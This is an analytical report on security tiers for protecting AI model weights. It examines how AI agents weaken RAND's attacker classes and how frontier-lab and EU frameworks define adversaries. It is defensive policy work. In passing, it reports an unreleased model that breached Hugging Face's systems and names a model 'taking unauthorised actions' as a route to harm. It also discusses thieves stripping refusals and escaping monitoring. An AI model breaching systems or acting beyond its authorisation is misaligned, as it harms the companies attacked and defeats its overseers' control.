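# Updating fixed-tier security requirements as AI raises attacker capacity

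## How security tiers for AI models work, and why stronger attackers unsettle them

A security tier is a level of protection built to stop one class of attacker. AI developers use tiers to decide how heavily to guard each model. A model with modest abilities may need only enough protection to keep out amateurs, while one that could help somebody make a biological weapon may need enough to stop organised criminals or a foreign intelligence service. The American research organisation RAND published a widely used scale in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which sorts attacks into five classes and sets a level of protection against each.

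Every such tier depends on an estimate of what attackers can do, and RAND's experts made their estimates by 2024. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do much of the skilled work of breaking into computers, for small groups as well as large ones. So a developer can fully meet a requirement and still be vulnerable to the attackers it was meant to stop.

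### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which encode its abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights, enough computing hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) can run the model. Needing the architecture offers little protection, since a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

RAND chose to concentrate on weights because they are the product of a model's main expenses, which are data, research and months of computing. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and someone who steals the weights pays only that running cost. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026),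 a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, likewise notes that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the means to train a model, while stolen weights can be used immediately.

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that once people have downloaded weights a company published on purpose, no one can recall all the copies, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. The same is true of stolen weights. The thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot monitor how it is used. Security therefore has to prevent even a single theft for as long as the model is worth stealing, against attackers who may become considerably more capable during that time.

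The tiers rest on expert judgement and on evidence from other kinds of break-ins, because there are too few known cases of stolen or leaked model weights to calibrate them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

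### Why there are tiers at all

Although theft is permanent, tiers don't require the strongest protection for every model, mainly because it is so burdensome. At the top of RAND's scale, a company has to rethink how it builds data centres and sharply limit its own researchers' access to the models they work on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which gives the "substantial innovation costs" of high security as a reason to use less of it where stolen weights would do less damage. Tiers let a company match the burden of security to the danger of theft.

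A company could do that matching privately, without a common scale, and general security standards have moved in that direction. The cybersecurity framework from NIST, the American standards institute, lets each organisation define its own requirements. RAND accepts this where a company mainly risks its own money, but sees a problem where the public would share the loss, because two companies can both claim robust security and mean very different things. A regulator or a rival can check such claims against a common set of levels. RAND also concedes that a fixed list can draw a security team's attention away from the particular weaknesses of its own systems, and it presents its levels as guidance, not as a compliance regime.

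### The five classes of attack

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each describes an operation by the people, time and money behind it and by what the attackers already have when they start.

| Class and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing prepared, no access |
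| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far less money and skill |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several trades, including spying and physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
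| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are rough upper limits, and the classes mark points along a continuum. The classes describe operations, although their titles name organisations. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A skilled criminal gang counts as OC2 while it runs untargeted attacks. Where a class's title and description conflict, RAND follows the description.

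OC3 is unusual because it groups outside gangs with insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who may misuse it, such as employees or contractors. A disgruntled researcher and a ransomware crew have little in common as attackers, and the defenses against them overlap only in part. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment.

### The five levels of protection

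RAND sets five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. A system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 operations. The other levels follow the same pattern, but RAND hedges more at the higher levels, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. Each level has a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that RAND estimates a system needs at a minimum. The lists are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

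SL1 is ordinary good practice. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and the company records who opens sensitive files and updates its software fairly often. At SL2, the company keeps the weights only on servers, not laptops, requires physical security keys for sensitive actions and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not address threats from insiders, though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

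From SL3 upwards, the defender has to assume that the attacker has an unexpected advantage, such as an insider's access or a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor and the security community have not yet found or fixed. Authorised staff at SL3 therefore reach the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult. The company also runs a programme to detect insiders who turn against it, and maintains two independent layers of security so that a failure in one does not expose the weights.

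At SL4, the company no longer relies on software alone at the critical points. It uses confidential computing, in which the hardware shields the weights even while the model is running, and it puts a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit helps because the weights of a leading model can fill terabytes. Sending one terabyte through a link capped at one megabyte a second takes more than eleven days, which gives the defenders time to notice. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security, because states can hold large stocks of zero-days.

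SL5 adds a completely isolated network for stored weights, mathematical verification of key hardware components and eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from the leading developers.

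The leading companies appear to be near the middle of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from early December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, the line between what criminals can do and what states can do matters most at present, and it is also the line AI seems most likely to blur.

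### Where the levels came from

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at leading AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, the researchers defined the five classes and then listed 38 attack vectors, which are methods that can bring an attacker closer to the weights. These range from stolen passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins. The researchers looked for evidence that nearly all of these methods had been used in real attacks.

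The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with SL1 protections. They reviewed draft scores, raised objections, and debated some of the scores in person at workshops. RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an arithmetic average. The scores and further rounds of consultation informed which measures went into each level.

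The benchmarks for the lower levels are fairly trustworthy, because the experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do and what belongs in SL1 and SL2. On SL3 they differed over details, but they disagreed more deeply about the levels above it. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are therefore best read as a reasonable compromise.

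The framework is also limited by its date, and this affects the lower levels too. RAND states that each score "estimates current feasibility" and that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially. It expects the benchmarks to need correction, and it names new tools that make existing attacks more accessible as one reason its scores may understate the threat. Yet when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework in July 2026, they still defined the 2024 classes by the same numbers of people, months and dollars.

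### A group of ten with AI agents

Suppose that ten experienced criminals spend six months trying to steal a model. This is OC3 almost word for word, and it comes to five person-years of work. An OC4 operation, at 100 people for a year, comes to 100. Now give the ten a set of AI agents that map the target's network, hunt for flaws and write attack code around the clock. If the agents multiply each member's output by twenty, the group matches the labour of an OC4 operation with its payroll unchanged. (The twenty is there to make the sum come out. It is not a measurement.)

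Uplift is how much more an attacker accomplishes with AI than without it. It disrupts a scale of tiers when weaker attackers gain abilities that only stronger ones had, because the gap between classes of attacker then narrows. This narrowing is called tier compression. If every class gained equally, the gaps would stay the same. There are signs that compression is happening. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that agents solved hacking exercises that had defeated people using chatbots a year earlier. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, found that an attacker's technical skill had become a weak guide to the risk they posed.

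The group of ten still has the headcount and budget of an OC3 attacker, but it can do more skilled work than that tier assumes. It lacks an intelligence service's legal cover and ability to tap the telephone network, and its AI agents cannot physically break into a site. RAND deliberately combined skill, money, staff, infrastructure and access into a single scale for simplicity, which works as long as they rise together. AI raises some of them and leaves others unchanged, so the group is now at OC4 in skill and at OC3 in the rest.

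Whether an SL3 system still stops the group depends on which of its measures rely on skilled labour being scarce. A narrow interface to the weights probably holds up fairly well, because it leaves little code to search, however many agents are searching. SL3's two independent security layers seem less reliable. RAND asks for four at SL4 because states have many zero-days, and the same reasoning applies to a gang of ten if agents can find many zero-days for it. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix the same flaws first. But the RAND report's researchers, writing for the Washington think tank IFP, expect attackers to have the advantage for a while, because a defender must evaluate, approve and coordinate a new tool before relying on it, while an attacker can simply try it.

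### Two ways to repair the scale

One solution is to keep each tier fixed in capability and let actors move between tiers. OC3 still means what ten professionals could do in 2024 without agents. The group in the example can now do more than that, so the people who classify threats move it up to OC4 or near it. The SL3 benchmark doesn't change, so "this system meets SL3" means the same thing in 2028 as it did in 2024. But any policy that required SL3 in order to stop criminals must now require SL4, or part of it.

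The other fix is to keep each tier tied to the same types of attacker. OC3 still refers to criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL3 requires stronger protections as those attackers become more capable. Policies that require SL3 don't need to be amended. But a system that met SL3 two years ago may not meet it today, so an SL3 rating is of little use without a date.

If the aim is to stop the same criminals, both repairs lead a developer to similar measures at a similar cost, but they differ in who has to act. With fixed tiers, the policy's owner must notice that the attackers have moved to a higher tier; with tiers that follow actors, whoever maintains the benchmark must notice the change and add to the benchmark. Fixed tiers also stop at OC5, so there is no higher tier for a state's best operation once AI agents take it beyond OC5's 1,000 people. This affects anyone building to the draft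 by Thiergart and colleagues, which keeps RAND's OC5 figures as its main adversary.

RAND's text is compatible with both repairs. Its class definitions include numbers that take precedence over the class titles, which suggests fixed tiers. But the definition of OC3 does not specify what tools the ten professionals have. If they have the tools of 2024, OC3 stays the same. If they have whatever tools are current each year, OC3 gets stronger over time even though its definition does not change, and the SL3 benchmark has to rise with it.

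If it is unclear whether tiers are fixed or follow actors, each party may wait for the other to act. The developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends only security level 2 (SL2) for certain models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stated reason is that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to threaten theft at the level of OC3 groups. If tiers are fixed, AI agents could make that claim false, so the developer has to keep checking it. If tiers follow actors, those actors stay in their old class as they become more capable, and the maintainer of the SL2 benchmark has to strengthen it. A developer who assumes that tiers follow actors, but relies on a benchmark whose maintainer assumes they are fixed, will keep applying the 2024 measures to attackers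 who have become too capable for them.

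## Finding the attacker assumptions in policies and standards

Policies seldom state whether their tiers are fixed or change with attackers' capacity. A reader has to infer this from the adversary definition, the part of a policy that specifies which attackers its protections must stop and which are out of scope. This definition is sometimes a single paragraph, but more often it is spread across a summary, a table of reasons, a footnote and a changelog, which don't always agree.

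The reader needs to find out who the protections must stop, who is out of scope and why, what AI tools the attacker is assumed to have, and what event would change any of this. Policies often leave out the attacker's tools, and a 2024 policy that omits them was probably written with the tools of 2024 in mind. The reason for an exclusion is easy to skip, but it matters as much as the exclusion itself, because the exclusion is no longer justified if the reason stops being true, even if the wording hasn't changed.

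### Anthropic's list of groups

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires the same standard for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The policy has since reached version 3.4, so this example may not match the company's current commitments.

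Anthropic introduced the definition, a list of groups, in version 2.0 in October 2024. The standard must stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and employees (though version 2.2 excludes the more sophisticated insiders). It must also stop state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not have to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or "a small number (~10) of non-state actors with state-level resourcing or backing" that can build new attack chains out of zero-days.

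In the executive summary, Anthropic describes the standard as strong protection against "non-state attackers" and lists no exceptions, so a reader who stopped there would miss that last group.

Anthropic justifies excluding these attackers by saying that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This claim is about what the attackers could do with the weights, not whether they could steal them. The reasoning makes sense for weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps an undergraduate. It makes less sense for the automated researcher, which would presumably be useful to a state.

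The further testing checks that the model has not reached the next threshold. For weapons, that threshold is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The exclusion is therefore reopened when the model becomes more capable, but not when attackers do.

The ASL-3 Security Standard does not mention attackers' AI tools, although other parts of the same policy address related issues. When Anthropic tests how dangerous a model is, its testers must allow for the resources of a realistic attacker, including fine-tuning (further training) and expert prompting. Anthropic's list of capabilities to watch has one entry, cyber operations, and the first example under it is the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains", which is almost exactly the skill that defines the ten excluded groups. Anthropic was therefore watching for AI that could do what those groups could already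 do, but no clause connects this to their exclusion.

### How "about ten" goes out of date

The count of "about ten" dates from October 2024 or earlier. If AI agents now let twenty criminal gangs (an invented number) build zero-day chains that they could not build then, must an ASL-3 system stop them?

If the number defines the exclusion, only the original ten groups are excluded. The gangs are still organised cybercrime groups, so they are in scope, and Anthropic has to stop twenty gangs whose skill it had treated as beyond this tier. If the description defines it, a gang that can use AI to do a state's work arguably has "state-level resourcing" and is out of scope. Anthropic then complies without changing anything, but its standard excludes thirty groups instead of ten.

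The literal wording supports keeping the gangs in scope, since they have neither a state's budget nor its backing. Anthropic's stated reason for leaving out the ten, that the model would add little to the harm they could do, supports this more strongly. The new gangs have become better at hacking but know no more biology than before, so a stolen model would help them as much as it would help anyone else. They therefore belong in scope, and the protections have to get stronger to keep them from stealing the model.

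The policy has no rule for this case. It leaves interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, and Anthropic promises to clarify ambiguities in the next update. The company must also re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year and plan how it will revise its threat model. Anthropic could notice the change during any of these steps, but none requires it to recount the groups.

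Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes how the company put the standard into practice, adds to the ambiguity. Instead of using the count, it excludes "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors". APT is the security industry's term for skilled intruders who stay inside a network for a long time, often on behalf of a state. This exclusion grows with every gang that reaches the APT level. Read literally, the document and version 2.2, both published in May 2025, conflict on whether the twenty gangs are excluded.

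The activation report does provide better for revision, because Anthropic commits to assessing risks as often as the rate of change in threats warrants. But its security section mentions AI tools only as something defenders use, with Claude helping staff review routine code changes.

AI can now do the work that set the ten groups apart. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI restricts these abilities, and its result doesn't show how many criminals have anything comparable. But a standard that excludes attackers with this skill because they are rare needs a new count of who has it.

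### Google DeepMind's level for each capability

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses RAND's security levels and recommends one for each dangerous capability. The company treats the recommended levels as the minimum the whole industry should apply.

It recommends "Security Level 2+" for all three kinds of misuse it covers: weapons of the kinds on Anthropic's list, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development. It recommends SL4 for a model that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at about the same cost, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly use it to build something much more dangerous.

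Google DeepMind created SL2+ by adding measures to RAND's SL2, such as dedicated insider-risk teams and red-teaming that imitates APT groups. These measures target insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", roughly the attackers in RAND's OC3, which SL3 is meant to stop. The framework does not specify how much of an OC3 operation an SL2+ system should withstand, so it is hard to test whether a system meets SL2+.

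According to a footnote, Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the benchmarks. The company can therefore add measures as attackers improve, and it expects the measures to "evolve substantially". This is close to a tier whose requirements keep up with attackers. But the company's choice of level for each capability still depends on particular beliefs about who would steal what.

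For weapons, the argument is that the actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to attempt an OC3-level theft. Version 3.1 raises the security level for misuse from RAND's plain SL2 but still relies on this argument. The spread of AI agents could weaken the argument, which also assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same people. A capable gang with no interest in weapons could steal the weights and sell them to someone who wants to use them for weapons.

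The reasoning about cyberattacks is easier to dispute. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists such attacks. It still recommends a security level aimed at insiders and non-state attackers because, it argues, society could respond to a theft with automated defence and other adaptations, and higher security would hinder innovation too much.

The main objection is that automated defence works only after defenders have found the flaws, written the fixes and installed them, while a thief can start attacking on the day of the theft and keep the theft secret. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and then widen access for defensive work. This would give defenders a head start, but they would lose it if someone stole a copy.

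Whoever holds a stolen cyber model can also use it to attack the systems that store other models, including those for which Google DeepMind recommends SL3 or SL4. Protection at the cyber threshold therefore affects how strong attackers are at every other threshold. The stated reason does not account for this.

Google DeepMind's position still has some merit. Defenders will have strong models too, the burden on researchers is real, and guarding one copy achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model. But the "potential" for automated defence is a forecast, and the framework sets no test for it, such as how fast defenders would have to fix flaws for the lower level to be safe. The argument is also weakest for the models most worth stealing, which are those well ahead of anything defenders have.

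Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its adequacy. A jump in criminals' abilities might qualify, although the text doesn't include that example. The recommended security levels may also change as the company's understanding of the risks changes. Both of the company's examples would lower the level: other public models with similar abilities have weaker security, or the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

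Google DeepMind also allows itself to accept a model's security as adequate if it matches what other models with similar capabilities receive. That test leaves out what attackers can do, so if every company is equally far behind them, every company passes. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the move to SL2+ but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. That matters a good deal when the company is judging whether its own security is "adequate".

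### OpenAI's unnamed adversaries

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) barely defines the adversary. Its security appendix describes practices that protect against "external and internal adversaries", which covers every possible attacker. For models that reach the framework's High threshold, the appendix requires layered defences, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring, red-teaming and outside audits. An auditor can check that each of these exists, but it is much harder to judge whether they are strong enough without a specified attacker.

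Such a definition makes no claim about attackers that events could prove wrong, so it cannot go out of date as "about ten" does. For the same reason, no change in attackers can show that the protections now fall short of it, and Anthropic's clause is easier to criticise because it is more informative.

AI-assisted attackers appear in the framework only outside its security appendix. In the table that explains the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High, OpenAI warns that a model able to break into all software could let actors working alone hack military systems, industrial systems "or OpenAI infrastructure". OpenAI had therefore foreseen an attacker who uses AI against the company itself, but its list of security practices contains nothing specific to that attacker.

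At the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. Under this rule, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls, which included better protection and encryption of the weights. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level.

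That confirmation, in *Path to Astra*, lists two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. It omits theft of the weights, although a thief could remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring that are meant to block malicious use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the 3 September release, mentions encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) but does not specify whether the encryption should keep out a gang, a state or a rogue employee.

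OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and commits to updating its security threat models as technologies and threats change. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the document after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI writes that it expects models soon to do most security work, "including defending against other models". That sentence would make a good start on an adversary definition.

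### The EU Code's instruction to write a definition

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires each developer to write its own adversary definition, in the form of a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections are meant to stop. The goal must cover outside non-state attackers, insiders and any others the developer expects, and must account for the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

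The word "expected" makes this more forward-looking than a count of groups, but it refers to the capabilities of the developer's own models, not of attackers' tools. A company whose model can find zero-days ought to infer that attackers will soon have something similar, and the Code leaves that inference to the company. The Code covers targeted attacks by states only if the developer expects them.

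The Code also discourages outdated assumptions more generally. In a template for such frameworks, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. This means one at the forefront of research and governance that goes beyond best practice. A developer that still assumed 2024's attackers in 2027 would struggle to defend its framework as state of the art. But the commitment applies to the framework as a whole, so a regulator would have to make the case about attacker assumptions separately.

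Outsiders may not be able to see the definition a developer writes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the framework the company keeps under the Code. The summary's security section covers encryption, access limits, staff screening and outside testing, but it does not name any class of outside attacker. The full framework may well name one. OpenAI assesses the framework at least every twelve months and considers factors including changes in model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Assessors could interpret either factor to include AI-assisted attackers.

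| Document | Attacker named | Category or capability | AI-assisted attackers | What prompts revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 Security Standard (policy versions 2.0 to 2.2) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and untargeted state programmes; excludes targeted state programmes and about ten non-state groups | Mostly category; the exclusions add a capability, new attack chains | Not in the security standard; the policy monitors AI's cyber abilities separately | Yearly re-approval of safeguards; a model nearing the next threshold |
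| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | For SL2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers; for SL3 and SL4, RAND's goals | Both, through RAND's classes | Not in the definitions of the levels | Yearly review, or sooner if the framework's adequacy is in serious doubt |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | "External and internal adversaries" | Neither | In the cyber risk table, not in the security appendix | Yearly review; changes in technologies and threats |
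| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Outside non-state attackers, insiders and others the developer expects | Category; the developer supplies the detail | Indirectly, through the expected capabilities of the developer's own models | Yearly assessment; the duty to stay state of the art |

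## Defining the attacker by capability and resources instead of by category

Anthropic's list of attackers consists mostly of categories, such as criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. These categories describe who the attackers are and why they attack, but include little information about what they can do. The wording of a policy to stop "cybercriminals" therefore stays the same when those criminals acquire AI agents.

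Sorting attackers by category is common. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adopts a list that the Canadian government and IBM both use: nation states, cybercriminals, hacktivists, terrorist groups, thrill seekers and insiders. It also notes that states sometimes direct or influence the criminals they shelter, and that some gangs include moonlighting state hackers. The "cybercriminals" category therefore covers both these hackers and a lone fraudster with a rented tool.

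A security policy can define attackers by a profile of their capability and resources instead of by category. For theft of model weights, a useful profile covers the attackers' skill, labour, time, money and equipment, any access they have before the attack, and whether a state protects them from arrest and prosecution. When AI changes one of these, whoever maintains the policy can update that entry and check which protections relied on the old one.

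### How titles displace definitions

RAND's five attacker classes are profiles with category names, and the profiles are supposed to take precedence over the names. That rule is hard to follow, and RAND itself doesn't follow it when it defines SL3 as a system that can likely thwart "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3)". This definition repeats the category name and omits the ten people and $1 million in the OC3 profile. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same wording for their own third level.

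Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveys the policies of twelve AI developers and quotes Google DeepMind on "RAND OC3 groups", as though OC3 were a set of organisations. Zhang also places the campaigns of the ransomware gang Conti among operations that cost between $1 million and $10 million. Conti fits OC3's title because it is a cybercrime syndicate, but its budget is above OC3's ceiling and within OC4's, though it has few of the state resources that come with OC4. A developer who goes by the title will believe that SL3 stops Conti, which RAND's definition doesn't support.

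### Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, scores attacks instead of categorizing attackers. When evaluators find a possible flaw in a product, they work out how somebody could exploit it and add up points for five factors. A higher total means a harder attack. A product with a known flaw can pass if the flaw is hard enough to exploit.

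| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day 0, up to a week 1, up to two weeks 2, up to a month 4, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient person 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

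Most of these values come from a guide for evaluators by IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. The highest come from *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), slides by the chair of an expert group at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices. IPA used an older edition of the methodology than O'Donoghue, who used the current one, Common Criteria (2022), but the two sets of values are consistent.

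The point total falls into a band named after the attacker who could carry out the attack. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems* lists the bands as Basic (0 to 9 points), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more). Products at the lowest three of the standard's seven assurance levels must resist Basic attackers, and products at the fourth level must also resist Enhanced-Basic attackers.

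In IPA's example, an expert adapts an attack tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks, for a total of 12. The product passes at the three lowest levels and fails at the fourth. If an AI agent supplied much of the expertise and cut the time to less than a day, someone proficient but not expert could do the work. The total would drop to 7, and the same product would fail at every level.

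The table compares this with a second, hypothetical attack on a well-guarded gateway to model weights. The attacker needs sensitive design information and moderately difficult access. The job takes an expert a month without AI and a proficient person a week with it.

| Factor | Adapted tool | Adapted tool, with AI | Guarded gateway | Guarded gateway, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
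| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 25 | 19 |
| Attacker needed | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | Beyond High | Moderate |

AI removes six points from the gateway and five from the other product, but the gateway keeps its 15 points from secrecy, limited access and equipment. Time and expertise can contribute 27 of the scheme's 57 possible points, and a defence that gets its score from those two factors is the most exposed to AI.

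The gateway may lose more points. O'Donoghue asks whether reverse engineering (working out a program's design from the finished product) should count as time instead of as knowledge of the product. If an agent can recover the design quickly, the gateway loses the seven points for sensitive information and its total falls to 12.

Equipment raises a related problem, because an AI model is itself equipment. A model offered only to selected testers would presumably count as bespoke, at seven points, and one that anybody can use would count as standard, at zero. Suppose that the adapted-tool attack needs such a restricted model, which writes the tool. The total is 10, so the product still passes at the three lowest levels. Once an equally good model becomes public, the total drops to 3. IPA gives the same score to an attack with a ready-made tool from the internet, which makes sense because an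 agent that can adapt any tool on request is about as useful to an attacker as a published tool.

The method can cover all of this without new rules. IPA tells evaluators to score every plausible way of exploiting a flaw, and the product must withstand them all, so an attacker with AI agents is one more scenario to score. It also warns that totals fall when hardware improves or new tools appear, and that evaluators must use current information instead of past experience. Evaluators still have to apply this to AI. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find and exploit a flaw. Yet the three levels of resistance to software attacks outlined in the same slides differ mainly in the attacker's expertise and time, the two things AI supplies most readily.

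The scoring has other gaps that matter more as agents improve. O'Donoghue describes an attack that took over the secure operating system on a phone by combining four flaws. On a variant of the scale made for smartcards, finding each flaw scored only six to eight points, and O'Donoghue concedes that the method doesn't really consider attacks in several parts. The method also excludes attacks that the product's assumed surroundings would prevent. That is reasonable for a firewall in a locked room, but a company guarding model weights has to consider that someone might bribe the person with the key. The scoring suits a single component, such as the gateway, better than a whole company.

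### Scales that use words

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the control systems that run factories and power plants, describes the attacker in words. It has four security levels, also abbreviated SL but unrelated to RAND's. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 covers attackers with the same skills but extended resources and high motivation.

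Skills, resources and motivation rise together in RAND's scale, but AI separates them. An amateur with a good AI agent could have the specialised skills of level 3 but the resources and motivation of level 2, and no level describes that person. An operator could classify attackers by their highest-rated quality, but then a great many amateurs would count as level 3.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, last revised in 2012) rates an adversary's capability from very low to very high according to expertise, resources and opportunities, and rates intent and targeting on separate scales. This separation is useful when AI makes an attacker more capable but no more motivated. However, the guide describes an adversary of moderate capability as having "moderate" resources and expertise, without tying the word to a number of people or a year. As ordinary attackers improve, assessors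 may come to expect more of a "moderate" adversary without anyone deciding to change the standard.

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, published in 2013 by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, sorts attackers into six tiers by what they can do with software flaws. Tier I attackers exploit known flaws with other people's tools, while tier II attackers use their own. Tier III attackers discover unknown flaws, and tier IV attackers do so in organised, well-funded teams. At tiers V and VI, states create flaws by tampering with products before they reach the customer. Tier VI states can combine this with all their military and intelligence powers.

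The Board's tiers handle AI better than RAND's in one respect, because they are defined by results instead of inputs. "Ten professionals" can achieve more each year as their tools improve, but "can discover unknown flaws" means the same thing whoever or whatever discovers them. A tier I attacker who obtains an agent that finds zero-days has moved up to tier III, and nobody needs to rewrite the scale. Cryptographers go further and state the strength of a key as the amount of computation needed to break it. But the Board's results don't measure scale. An attacker who finds one new flaw a year and one who finds one a day both qualify for tier III, although the second is far more dangerous to a company with two layers of security. The Board also falls back on categories at the top of its scale, where it assumes that only states can create flaws. A practical definition probably needs both inputs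 and results.

### OC3 and OC4 as profiles

RAND's definitions already contain most of the information for an attacker profile. A profile of OC3 by dimension needs two columns, because the outside group and the insider it covers have almost opposite strengths.

| Dimension | OC3, outside group | OC3, insider | OC4 | Does AI narrow the gap to OC4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
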